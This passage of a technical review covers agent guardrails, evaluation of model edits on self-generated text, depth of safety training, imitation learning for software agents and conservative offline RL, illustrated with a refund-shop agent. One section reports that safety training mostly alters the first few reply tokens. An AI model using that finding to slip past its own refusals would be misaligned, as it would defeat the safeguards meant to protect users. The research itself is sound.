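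*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) takes a different approach, in which the guardrail learns from the outcomes of simulated rollouts. Its starting point is that refusing to act isn't always safe, as with a car that stops responding in moving traffic. The idea comes from control theory. Let the margin ℓ(s) be positive as long as nothing has gone wrong and negative once a failure has occurred, such as a collision or a bankruptcy. A state's safety value is then

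V(s) = max over recovery policies of (the lowest margin ℓ reached in the rollout from s).

If V(s) is positive, at least one way of continuing from state s avoids failure. These states make up the set Ω* in the theorem by Oh and colleagues on safety filters. The guardrail uses reinforcement learning to learn an estimate of this value and a recovery policy. It monitors the agent's actions and replaces any that look likely to lead to failure with safer ones. In simulated driving and online commerce, these guardrails kept language-model agents from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their task performance.

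In the refund example, such a guardrail might replace an early refund with a request for the customer's order number and e-mail address. The next state would contain this identity question and the customer's answer, and the agent would never read "refund refused". The shop's logs contain many such exchanges, so this is an advantage if unfamiliar refusals cause the trouble.

However, the approach moves some of the risk into the guardrail. Its estimate of future harm is subject to extrapolation error, like the learned filter's estimate in *FAITH*. The guardrail also needs a simulator where failures do no harm. Simulated customers are easy to produce but may not react to an unexpected identity question as real ones would.

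### Separating unfamiliarity from weak ability and bad guardrails

Three explanations remain for a failure after a block: the state was unfamiliar, the agent couldn't have done the task anyway, or the guardrail was wrong. A version of the simulator test proposed for control policies could separate them, by continuing the same conversation in several ways. The developer would save the shop's simulated conversations at the moment when the agent first proposes an early refund, together with the database and the simulated customer, and then run copies of each under these conditions:

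| Condition | What changes | What a large drop in failures would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary block | Nothing; this is the comparison point | – |
| No refusal | Remove the refused call and state the identity rule in the instructions | The refusal itself causes trouble |
| Perfect guardrail | Use the task's known answer to decide what to block, with the same wording | The guardrail's mistakes cause trouble |
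| Agent trained on refusals | Fine-tune the model on varied refusals from other tasks | Unfamiliarity causes trouble |

As an invented example, suppose the agent fails in 40% of conversations after an ordinary block. If it also fails in 35% of conversations without a refusal, and a perfect guardrail doesn't help, the agent is mostly weak at the task itself. If it fails in only 10% without a refusal, the refusal accounts for about 30 percentage points of the failures, and the other conditions can show why it has that effect.

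The last condition needs a control, because any extra training might help. A second copy of the model should train on the same number of conversations from the same tasks, but with no refusals in them, and both copies should also run in the condition without a refusal. If training on refusals helps only after a block, that supports the unfamiliarity explanation. An equal improvement in both conditions would mean that the training simply made the agent better at the task.

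Even then, the model may have learned how to reply well to refusals, not just become used to them. An easier test avoids this problem by changing only the wording. The guardrail gives the same reason and next step in two phrasings, one to which the model assigns a high probability and one to which it assigns a low probability but can still paraphrase correctly. If the model fails more often with the low-probability phrasing, the unfamiliar wording itself is causing failures.

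To test for compounding, the developer would count errors at each step after the block and subtract the errors at the same step in the condition without a refusal. If Dantas and colleagues' hypothesis is right, the difference should grow. If it shrinks to zero within a few steps, the agent is recovering.

Smaller effects take more conversations to detect. The developer needs about 30 conversations per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 10%, but almost 1,500 for a fall from 40% to 35%. *TACT-Bench* would be a good place to start because its tasks already record which calls are authorized and which are forbidden, so a perfect guardrail could use those records directly.

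## Do edits to a language model hold on text the edited model writes itself?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the state from which the model chooses the next. After a guardrail blocks an agent, for example, the state contains the guardrail's message and everything the agent has written so far. An edit can therefore pass a test on text that the developer supplies and still fail when the model has to continue from its own words. In research on editing facts in language models, about 96% of edits succeeded under the usual tests, but only 38.5% did in realistic question answering. Part of this gap arises because the usual tests supply text to the model, and the rest comes from other shortcuts in the tests.

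### How supplied text hides errors

The probability that a model answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A wrong first token therefore changes every later factor. Many tests of edits miss this effect because they use teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. The model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones.

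Suppose the shop's developer fine-tunes the model to reply "Please confirm your e-mail address before I issue the refund," but the edited model, writing on its own, would still say "Your refund is on its way." A teacher-forced test counts "Your" as an error, then supplies the correct first word, "Please". With that word in place, the model gets the other nine right and scores 90%, even though it would have sent the customer the wrong reply.

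*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the same reason for using free writing as a core measure: teacher forcing corrects the input at every step, so errors can't accumulate. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that testing with teacher forcing is still common.

### Model editing under realistic conditions

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested six ways of correcting a fact in a model. FT-M fine-tunes some of the weights. MEND uses a second network to predict the weight change. ROME and MEMIT locate the weights that seem to store the fact and change those. GRACE and WISE add a separate memory to the model. The paper applied these methods to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions each model had answered wrongly before the edit.

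The usual test asks the same bare question that the edit used. It applies teacher forcing, cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, and scores the share of matching tokens. The realistic test adds task instructions, lets the model write until it stops, and has another language model judge the answer. The table gives the percentage of success on their new set of questions, averaged over the models:

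| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 | 58 | 40 |
| MEND (two models) | 92 | 44 | 0 |
| ROME | 93 | 61 | under 1 |
| MEMIT | 92 | 59 | under 1 |
| GRACE | 99 | 2 | 2 |
| WISE | 96 | 12 | 11 |

The 38.5% figure is for one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and the average over all three models is 38.9%. Success also fell on two older sets of questions, from about 96% to 44% on one and to 56% on the other, so harder questions don't explain the drop. Large differences between methods also don't show up in the usual test. GRACE scores higher than ROME on it, although ROME's edits usually work in practice and GRACE's almost never do.

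After a developer makes 1,000 edits one after another, average success is 9.3% (last column), and most of that comes from FT-M. This collapse has a different cause from the first drop, since ROME and MEMIT score 11% or less even under the usual test. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches, the first batch worked well initially but failed more often as they added the others. The later edits seem to damage the earlier ones, so this problem only affects developers who edit the same weights repeatedly.

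### How much of the gap is due to teacher forcing

Yang and colleagues also changed the parts of the test separately, using five of the methods on Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions. Averaged over the methods, success falls from 97.1% with all the usual settings to 34.4% with all the realistic ones. The contribution of each change, in percentage points, depends on when the task instructions are added:

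| Change to the test | Instructions added first | Instructions added last |
|---|---|---|
| Add task instructions | −16.6 | +4.7 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | −19.2 | −4.0 |
| Judge the answer instead of matching tokens | −6.8 | −2.5 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | −20.0 | −60.9 |
| All four changes | −62.7 | −62.7 |

Removing teacher forcing therefore lowers the score by 4 points if done before adding instructions and by 19 if done after. When the question is the exact one used for the edit, the model seldom starts its answer wrongly, so teacher forcing hides few errors. Adding instructions makes the prompt less familiar and mistakes more common. But instructions also help the model stop in time, so adding them last raises the score. GRACE distorts the averages somewhat because it fails almost completely once the prompt changes. Without GRACE, the score in the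 first column drops 6.1 points when instructions are added and 14.6 when teacher forcing is removed.

The loss from letting the model decide when to stop also involves text that the model writes itself. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", but went on to say that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The edit did not determine what should follow the target answer. Some of this loss may have little to do with the edit, since an unedited model can also ramble when given a bare question.

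Removing teacher forcing alone is therefore not enough. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a newer editing method, lets the model write freely but still cuts the answer at the target length and counts matching tokens. In the experiments on Llama-3-8b, the average score on bare questions was 93% under those settings, but 30% when the model ended its own answers and a judge assessed them.

Even a correct answer in free text may come from a shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models also tend to give the new answer when the question is negated. For example, a model edited to name a woman's husband might give the same name when asked who was *not* her husband. Such an edit ties an answer to certain words without changing the model's knowledge. The shop's model would fail in the same way if it asked for identification whenever a message contained the word "refund",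 even when the customer only wanted to know how long refunds take.

### Measuring side effects

A weight edit should also leave all other behavior unchanged, and the usual tests measure this badly too. They compare the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with reference answers that the model may not have given even before the edit.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on an unedited model in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave answers consistent with the reference on only 33% of 2,000 questions from a standard set. Its teacher-forced score was 40.6% on that 33% and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew the answer. One reason is that parts of an answer predict each other. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was,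 so it could forget a fact entirely and lose very little on this measure.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with its own earlier version, without any reference answer. The simplest version of their measure is

change(q) = KL( f(q) ‖ f*(q) ),

where f(q) and f*(q) are the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to the next token after question q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two are identical. When they strengthened the part of an editing method that protects other knowledge, measures of this kind responded much more clearly than the usual scores did.

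This comparison suits behavioral edits well because it needs no single correct answer. But it is made only at the end of a supplied question, before the edited model has written anything. Two models can agree closely at that point and still diverge later, after one happens to pick an unusual word. A developer could extend the measure by letting the edited model write whole replies and comparing the two models' probabilities at each token.

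### How deep safety training goes

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) makes such a token-by-token comparison for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The probabilities before and after training differed mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. Those tokens strongly influence the rest. When the researchers took models without safety training and started their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than the first few tokens.

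Qi and colleagues attribute this to the states covered in training. People rarely write example replies that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely reaches states where it would need to correct itself. Adding examples of replies that recover from a bad start extended the training's effect to later tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. If a model gives the correct next token probability p, training adjusts that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. After a few words of refusal, the original model can already continue the refusal, so p is high and training on the later words changes the model little. Their theorem assumes that p approaches 1. In the models they measured, p levels off nearer 0.5, which would weaken the training signal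 at later tokens but not remove it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also point to a weak signal at later positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a divergence from the original model of about 1.8 at the start of a reply and 0.5 later on.

Other training methods can change this pattern. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted the training examples from easy to hard and updated the comparison model between stages. The effect reached further into the reply, and the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar sets of requests was 13.6 percentage points lower than with standard training. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training the model's reasoning produced a large divergence throughout the reply on safety questions, with little change on general ones.

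A deeper change isn't always necessary, though. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an explicit assessment of the request before it replies. The divergence peaks around the decision and then fades, because the decision controls what comes next. Lyu and colleagues also argue that the target should be a model that can return to a refusal from any point in its reply, rather than depth. Models may already have the knowledge this requires. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found internal signs that a model recognizes harmful content more clearly as its reply gets longer, even if the reply doesn't reflect this.

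These results don't show that safety training is always superficial. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence holds for selected models and settings and doesn't establish that training changes only a model's style. Divergence also doesn't measure safety, since many of the tokens that Bach and colleagues found the original model still favored were punctuation and formatting.

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence on harmful answers that another model had written and that a safety-trained model would rarely produce itself. Teacher forcing hides weaknesses that matter in use because it supplies text better than the model's own, but supplying worse text reveals weaknesses that may seldom matter. If the shop's fine-tuned model opens with an identity question in 999 of 1,000 conversations, a shallow edit is nearly good enough, although in the one conversation that opens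 with "Your refund", the model could continue exactly as it would have before the edit.

### Drift from turn to turn

The text that accumulates as an agent works includes tool results as well as the model's own words. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, moved away from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert they had learned to copy. Each model attempted ten software repairs 50 times.

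At every turn, the researchers used another network to convert the whole history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, in which similar texts get similar numbers. They then compared groups of student and expert histories using the Fréchet distance, whose square is

d² = ‖μ_S − μ_E‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_E − 2(Σ_S Σ_E)^½).

Here μ_S and μ_E are the average positions of the student's and expert's histories, the matrices Σ_S and Σ_E describe how widely those histories spread, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if both groups have the same average and spread.

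For both students, the distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. Each group contained only ten histories, too few to estimate a spread in 4,096 dimensions well. But groups of expert runs stayed close together when compared with each other in the same way, so small groups alone can't explain the trend.

The measurement shows that the histories drift apart, as the theory of compounding errors predicts, but it doesn't show that the students act worse as a result. Two agents can repair the same fault in different ways, and an early difference in wording stays in the history permanently. Experiments that train the students in the states they reach themselves make it easier to judge whether the drift does harm.

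### Training in the student's own states

Lauffer and colleagues let the student start a repair and hand over to the expert at a random turn within the first 30. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the fault before the expert found and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs that passed the software's tests, removed those with long repetitive loops, and trained the student on the expert's part of each remaining run. They call these runs on-policy expert corrections.

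The larger student initially solved 31.2% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Training on 2,000 complete expert runs raised this to about 34.4%. Replacing half of the runs with corrections, for a total of 1,922 examples, gave 39.0%, about 4.6 points (23 issues) more than expert runs alone with a similar amount of data. The best mixture reached 40.0%.

Training a student on its own actions works poorly, even when the runs end well. The larger student scored 40.0% when the parts it had written itself were left out of training, but 31.8% when they were included, which erased nearly all of the benefit. Loops in the training runs also hurt performance. On SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark, the smaller student improved from 13.3% to 17% with the filter but dropped to 11% without it, although every training run had passed the tests.

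The software agents that Li and colleagues trained with DAgger give another estimate of the benefit. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, in percent, were:

| Training | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Distillation in the student's own runs | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
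| DAgger, switching at each turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning. DAgger adds another 4.4 and 6.4 points, but distillation adds only 0.5 and 2.8, so visiting the student's own states isn't enough by itself. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak student acting alone gets stuck early, while a teacher that occasionally intervenes keeps the run going and shows how to recover.

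They also checked how closely the 4-billion-parameter model matched the teacher in states the model reached itself. With ordinary fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. A developer who measured divergence only on the teacher's runs could miss that rise.

Learning from the student's own mistakes also helped in a different task. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student model to write programs that test chip designs, with a simulator reporting how much of each design a program exercised. Training on the teacher's runs raised the pass rate from 28.4% to 60.2%. Training on the teacher's corrections of the student's own drafts, mainly the worst ones, raised it to 67.0%. Finally, training the student on its own most successful corrections raised it to 69.2%,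 above the teacher's 63.9%. Each stage added data as well as new states, but training on the teacher's corrections of student drafts also beat training on teacher-only runs when both used the same number of simulator calls and examples.

### What the repair costs

These gains come from teaching small models a whole skill, which is a much larger change than a narrow edit. They suggest that the shop's developer could improve her agent by training it on conversations the edited agent has started, including those in which it reads "refund refused". But in the software experiments, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were a few percentage points, and even the best student failed most of the tasks.

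The main expense is the expert. Suppose the edited agent runs 1,000 conversations with 12 messages each. DAgger needs a correct reply for every message, which would take an employee 200 hours at one minute per reply. If the employee instead takes over halfway through each conversation, the time falls to 100 hours, but a real or simulated customer has to be there to answer. A stronger model could do this work far more cheaply, but the student would also learn that model's mistakes. Automatic scoring can also be slow. Each simulator run takes at least seconds in the chip experiments and can take hours in industry.

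The corrections also go out of date, because the student reaches different states as it learns and the old conversations become less typical of what it does. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new corrections in several rounds, which multiplies the work.

Testing the edited agent on its own text needs no expert replies, though it doesn't fix the problems it finds. Reading 100 of the agent's complete conversations, at three minutes each, takes five hours. Replaying old conversations is quicker but has the same weakness as teacher forcing, because the old agent wrote everything before the new reply. If the developer retrains the model after the test, she needs new conversations, because the retrained model will write different ones.

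## Can conservative value estimates show that an edit is unsafe?

A conservative value estimate can't show that an edit is unsafe, because it is a lower bound. Suppose a developer will release an edited agent only if its average score is at least 0.85 out of 1. If a reliable lower bound is 0.88, the edit passes. If the lower bound is 0.60, the true score could be anything from 0.60 to 1. To show that the edit falls short, the developer would need an upper bound below 0.85.

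A lower bound could still be useful for approving edits, since it can be computed from old logs without running the edited agent. But it would have to stay reasonably high for good edits and cover the states that an edit leads to.

### How conservative Q-learning lowers an estimate

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known method, often shortened to CQL. They designed it to counter the overestimates that arise when a learner rates actions missing from its log. Most researchers use it to train policies, but it can also evaluate a fixed one, which is what the developer needs. Let π be the edited policy and π_b the policy that produced the log. Training adjusts the value network Q to minimize

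α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_log[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_log[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

All states s come from the log. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning, except that the target uses the next action π would choose instead of the highest-rated one. The E_π term lowers the values of actions that π would choose, and the E_log term raises the values of actions in the log. If π chooses an action as often as it appears in the log, the two effects cancel. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment.

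To see how far the estimate falls, suppose Q can take any value for each state and action separately. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to Q(s, a) is zero:

α · (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)) + π_b(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − target) = 0.

Solving for Q(s, a) gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1).

An action that π takes more often than the log did therefore gets a lower value, and one that π takes less often gets a slightly higher one. Averaged over the actions π would choose, the state's value falls by

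penalty(s) = α · Σ π(a | s) · (π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1).

The sum is zero if the two policies are identical in s and positive otherwise. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies it as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Penalties in later states also lower the estimate, because each target includes the estimated value of the next state.

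Kumar and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of a state's value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The proof requires that the state be in the log, that the logged policy have some chance of taking each action there, and that α be large enough to outweigh the sampling error in the log. The required α shrinks as the log grows. They extend the result from tables to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

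In practice the bound held in the three cases they checked. Each used a different log from a simulated hopping robot, and the table shows the predicted value minus the true one:

| Source of the log | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
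| Medium policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

The comparison included BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the logged data. Only the two versions of conservative Q-learning (CQL) never overestimated the policy's value, and the term that raises estimates for logged actions made CQL's lower bound much tighter. However, these results are averages over logged states, and nothing in the method lowers the estimate for any other state.

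### A large edit looks bad whether or not it is

Suppose that when customers asked for a refund, the logged agent requested identification 2% of the time and paid at once 98% of the time. The edited agent requests identification 90% of the time and pays at once 10% of the time. With α = 0.1, the penalty is

0.1 · [0.9 · (0.9/0.02 − 1) + 0.1 · (0.1/0.98 − 1)] = 0.1 · (39.6 − 0.09) ≈ 3.95.

A whole conversation scores between 0 and 1, so the estimate for this state is below −2.9. It is a valid lower bound, but the developer already knew that the score can't be negative.

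The penalty doesn't depend on what the actions are. It would still be 3.95 if the edit had made the agent send refunds to a new address without asking, and that action had also risen from 2% to 90%. The estimate falls because the edited policy behaves differently from the log, but a deliberate edit is supposed to change behavior. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same drawback for cautious methods in general, which avoid regions with little data even where the true value might be high.

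The logged rewards can still show which of two edits is better if both change the probabilities by the same amount, because their penalties are then equal. But when edits differ in size, the penalty can easily outweigh the rewards. For example, an edit that triples the rate of a rare, harmful action from 0.1% to 0.3% incurs a penalty of only 0.0004, so it can look far better than a large helpful edit.

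The result also depends heavily on α, since the penalty is proportional to it. At α = 0.001, the penalty for the identification edit is 0.04, small enough for the estimate to be informative. But the developer can't just choose that value, because the proof requires α to be large enough to cover the sampling error. A hundred times as much data in each state would reduce the required α by a factor of ten.

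For a language model, the penalty also depends on what counts as an action. In the example, "request identification" covers every message that does so, however the agent words it. If each distinct message is a separate action, small changes in token probabilities compound over the length of the message. Suppose an edit changes each token's probabilities independently, with a χ² divergence of 0.01 per token. The divergence for a whole message of n tokens is then 1.01ⁿ − 1, which is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 144 for 500. At α = 0.1, the longer message has a penalty of about 14, even if the edit changed only style. Grouping messages by what they do avoids this, but somebody has to define the groups.

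The shop's guardrail raises a different problem because it leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. If π refers to the network alone, the penalty is zero in every logged state and the estimate describes the old agent. If "receive a refusal" counts as an extra action of the edited policy, as in the performance difference lemma, the logged probability of that action is zero and the penalty is infinite. In both cases, the estimate gives no information about how the agent behaves after it reads "refund refused".

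### Other forms of caution

Kostrikov and colleagues introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL) in 2021. It never evaluates unlogged actions during training. Instead, it estimates how good the better logged actions are in each state and uses that estimate in its training targets, an approach called in-sample learning. This removes the main source of overestimation without penalizing every departure from the log. But the network still outputs a value for any state, and nothing makes that value low or accurate for states outside the log.

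A more direct approach is to subtract a margin that reflects how uncertain each estimate is. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, supply the theory for tasks of fixed length. Their estimate is

Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a).

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires that, with high probability, the margin Γ be at least as large as the error in the other two terms for every state and action at once. Each step then makes Q̂ too low by between 0 and 2Γ. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q̂ therefore falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's own path.

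Conservative value estimates solve a problem that Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, where a poor action looks good because the log contains a few lucky examples of it. A shortage of data then does harm only when it affects the best actions, and Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid that loss.

In a small problem where we can count the number of examples n of each state-action pair, the margin can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a pair with four examples gets a margin 50 times as large as one with 10,000. A state that never occurs in the log gets the largest margin. Uncertainty penalties can therefore account for unfamiliar states if the margins are right.

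With neural networks, nobody knows the right margin. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses half the difference between two value networks' estimates, but two networks can agree and both be wrong. This could happen on unfamiliar inputs, where Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that networks often drift toward a constant. Two networks that drift toward the same constant would show little disagreement. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, even the lowest of 20 estimates was too high by thousands.

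*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes a gentler penalty. It lowers the values only of actions far outside what the robot can physically do, so that the network's estimates slope downward beyond the data. It does not directly penalize unusual but possible actions. Like CQL, the method deals with unfamiliar actions, not unfamiliar states.

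MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a model of the environment from the log. Wherever the log has too little data on a state and action, the model sends the agent to a permanent failure state with a very low reward.

For the shop's guardrail, the developer can use this idea to work out a bound by hand. She applies the new rule to the old logs and finds that it would have blocked something in 5% of conversations and left the other 95% unchanged. If the old agent scored 0.90 and she counts every blocked conversation as a failure, the edited agent scores at least 0.85, which is enough to approve the guardrail if the shop requires 0.85. If the shop already gave early refunds a score of 0, the bound is 0.90, because blocking those conversations can't lower their score. However, the bound assumes that every customer who meets a refusal has a bad experience, so she can't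 use it to find out whether that is true.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), by Laroche and colleagues, returns to the base policy instead. If the log has fewer than a set number of examples of an action in a state, the new policy takes that action there exactly as often as the base policy did. Suppose the minimum is 100 examples, and 2% of logged refund requests led to an identification request. A log of 10,000 refund requests then contains 200 examples, so the edit may go ahead, but a log of 1,000 contains only 20, so the method undoes the edit.

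Returning to the base policy is sensible if that policy is known to be acceptable. But it offers no protection after a refusal, because the shop's guardrail already defaults to the base model at that point and nobody has checked what the model does there.

| Method | Treatment of thin data | Unfamiliar states | What it gives the developer after "refund refused" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Lowers values of actions that are rarer in the log | Not covered | No bound |
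| IQL | Learns only from logged actions | Not covered | An unchecked guess |
| Uncertainty penalty | Subtracts a margin | Covered if the margin is right | A very low estimate |
| MOReL | Assumes failure | Covered | A failure, by assumption |
| SPIBB | Copies the base policy | Covered only by copying | The base model's behavior, untested |

Conservative estimates are more useful for building some edits than for judging them. In the earlier re-ranking example, the one unfamiliar reply ranks first 44% of the time, although all ten replies are equally good. If the developer subtracts from each score its own standard deviation, this falls to about 15%, close to the fair share of 10%.

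### Choosing between policies

The evidence that conservative values can rank policies comes from a narrower task than comparing an edited policy with its base. In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) use CQL's values to choose between versions of a robot policy saved during a single training run. They track the average value of the logged actions and, if it rises and then falls, pick the version at the peak. They attribute the fall to the network giving unlogged actions such low values that the policy goes back to copying the log.

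Together with rules for adjusting the network and its training, this raised success to 70% on two real robot arm tasks where the first attempts had failed completely. Kumar and colleagues stress that they are not trying to estimate precisely how good a policy is. In their method, a falling value is a sign that training has gone on too long, not a sign of danger.

The makeup of the log also matters. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL did worse on two simulated robots as the share of random data in a mixture of random and expert data increased. This is probably because the penalty compares a policy with the log as a whole, so an expert policy differs greatly from a mostly random log even though the log contains expert examples.

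### Good behavior from wrong rewards

A cautious method can produce good behavior even if its value estimates contain no useful information about the task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods, many of them on rewards that had deliberately been set to zero, replaced with random numbers, or reversed in sign. On several logs from the hopping robot and a two-legged walking robot, two strongly pessimistic methods still learned to move well with these wrong rewards, and occasionally did better than with the true ones.

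The explanation involves both the agent's caution and the way the data were recorded. Recording stops when the robot falls, so long recordings come from robots that stayed upright. A cautious agent tries to stay within the data for as long as possible, so it must also stay upright, whatever its rewards are. Li and colleagues call this incentive a survival instinct. The effect largely disappeared for a running robot whose recordings were all 1,000 steps long. For that robot, agents trained on wrong rewards usually did no better than the policy that had produced the recordings.

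CQL benefited less than the two most pessimistic methods. With wrong rewards, it mostly failed on the walking robot's data, except for data from an expert. So a method called "conservative" won't necessarily keep an agent within its data.

Good results from a cautious method don't prove that its estimates can distinguish good edits from bad ones. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. The developer could adapt this by setting every reward to zero and recomputing the estimates. If the ranking of the edits stays the same, it reflects only their distance from the log.

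The behavior in the log also matters. Li and colleagues prove that if the log covers only safe states, and some policy can stay within those states, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states. This result doesn't apply to the shop's log, because it contains many early refunds.

She could delete those steps before training an agent on the log. On a set of simulated safety tasks, Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step and trained their two pessimistic methods as usual. The resulting agents did about as well as the best specialized safety method for each task, except on the tasks that involved moving in a circle, where they often broke the safety rules.

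### Safety filters trained on logs

In a learned safety filter, the conservative term can apply to states directly. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains a network B to give positive scores to safe states and negative scores to unsafe ones. The filter replaces a proposed action with the closest one that keeps B from falling too fast. The conservative term works much like the one in CQL. For each safe state in the log, it samples random actions, predicts the resulting states with a learned model, and lowers the scores of those states, especially the highest ones. Other terms keep the scores of logged states positive if they are safe and negative if they are unsafe.

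They compared this filter with one trained in the same way but without the conservative term. The navigation figures are averages over the two controllers that they also ran without a filter, and the robot figures are averages over five. A cost below 1 counts as safe:

| Task | Measure | No filter | Ordinary learned filter | Conservative filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from images | Runs with a collision | 29% | 11% | 0% |
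| Navigation from images | Runs that reached the goal | 95% | 73% | 90% |
| Swimming robot | Cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 |
| Swimming robot | Reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Hopping robot | Cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Hopping robot | Reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The ordinary filter made the swimming robot less safe on average, with the cost rising for two of the five controllers and staying level or falling for the other three. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the filter may have pushed the robot further from the logged states on this task, which would be a clear case of an edit failing in the unfamiliar states it creates. The conservative filter prevented most of the increase in cost, although the cost for one controller stayed above 1 on both robots.

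A filter can be so cautious that it keeps an agent from completing its task. Tabbara and Sibai also tested an earlier method that labels a state unsafe if an unlikely action leads there. On a simpler navigation task, the agent using the two learned controllers reached its goal in fewer than 10% of runs with that filter, compared with about 95% without it. Some of the states the filter labeled unsafe overlapped with safe ones in the log.

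The new method is less sensitive to its settings, but it has no formal guarantee, and the strength of its conservative term still needs tuning before the filter reliably treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. The improvements were visible only when the filtered agents ran in simulation, so they support training filters conservatively, but not approving a filter from its scores alone.

### Treatment policies tested on hospital records

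Medical policies are harder to check, because trial runs on patients are unacceptable. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 18,923 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis from the MIMIC-III database. Every four hours, a policy chooses doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Yan and colleagues argue that conservative Q-learning (CQL) is not enough, because even a sequence of familiar treatments can bring a patient into a condition that the records barely cover.

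They add a classifier, the guardian, that estimates whether a combination of patient state and treatment resembles those in the records. During training, the policy must keep its expected number of unfamiliar combinations below a limit. Unlike the shop's guardrail, the guardian doesn't intervene when the policy runs. In their plots, policies trained without the guardian, including those trained with CQL, often reached states outside the records, while policies trained with it stayed close to them.

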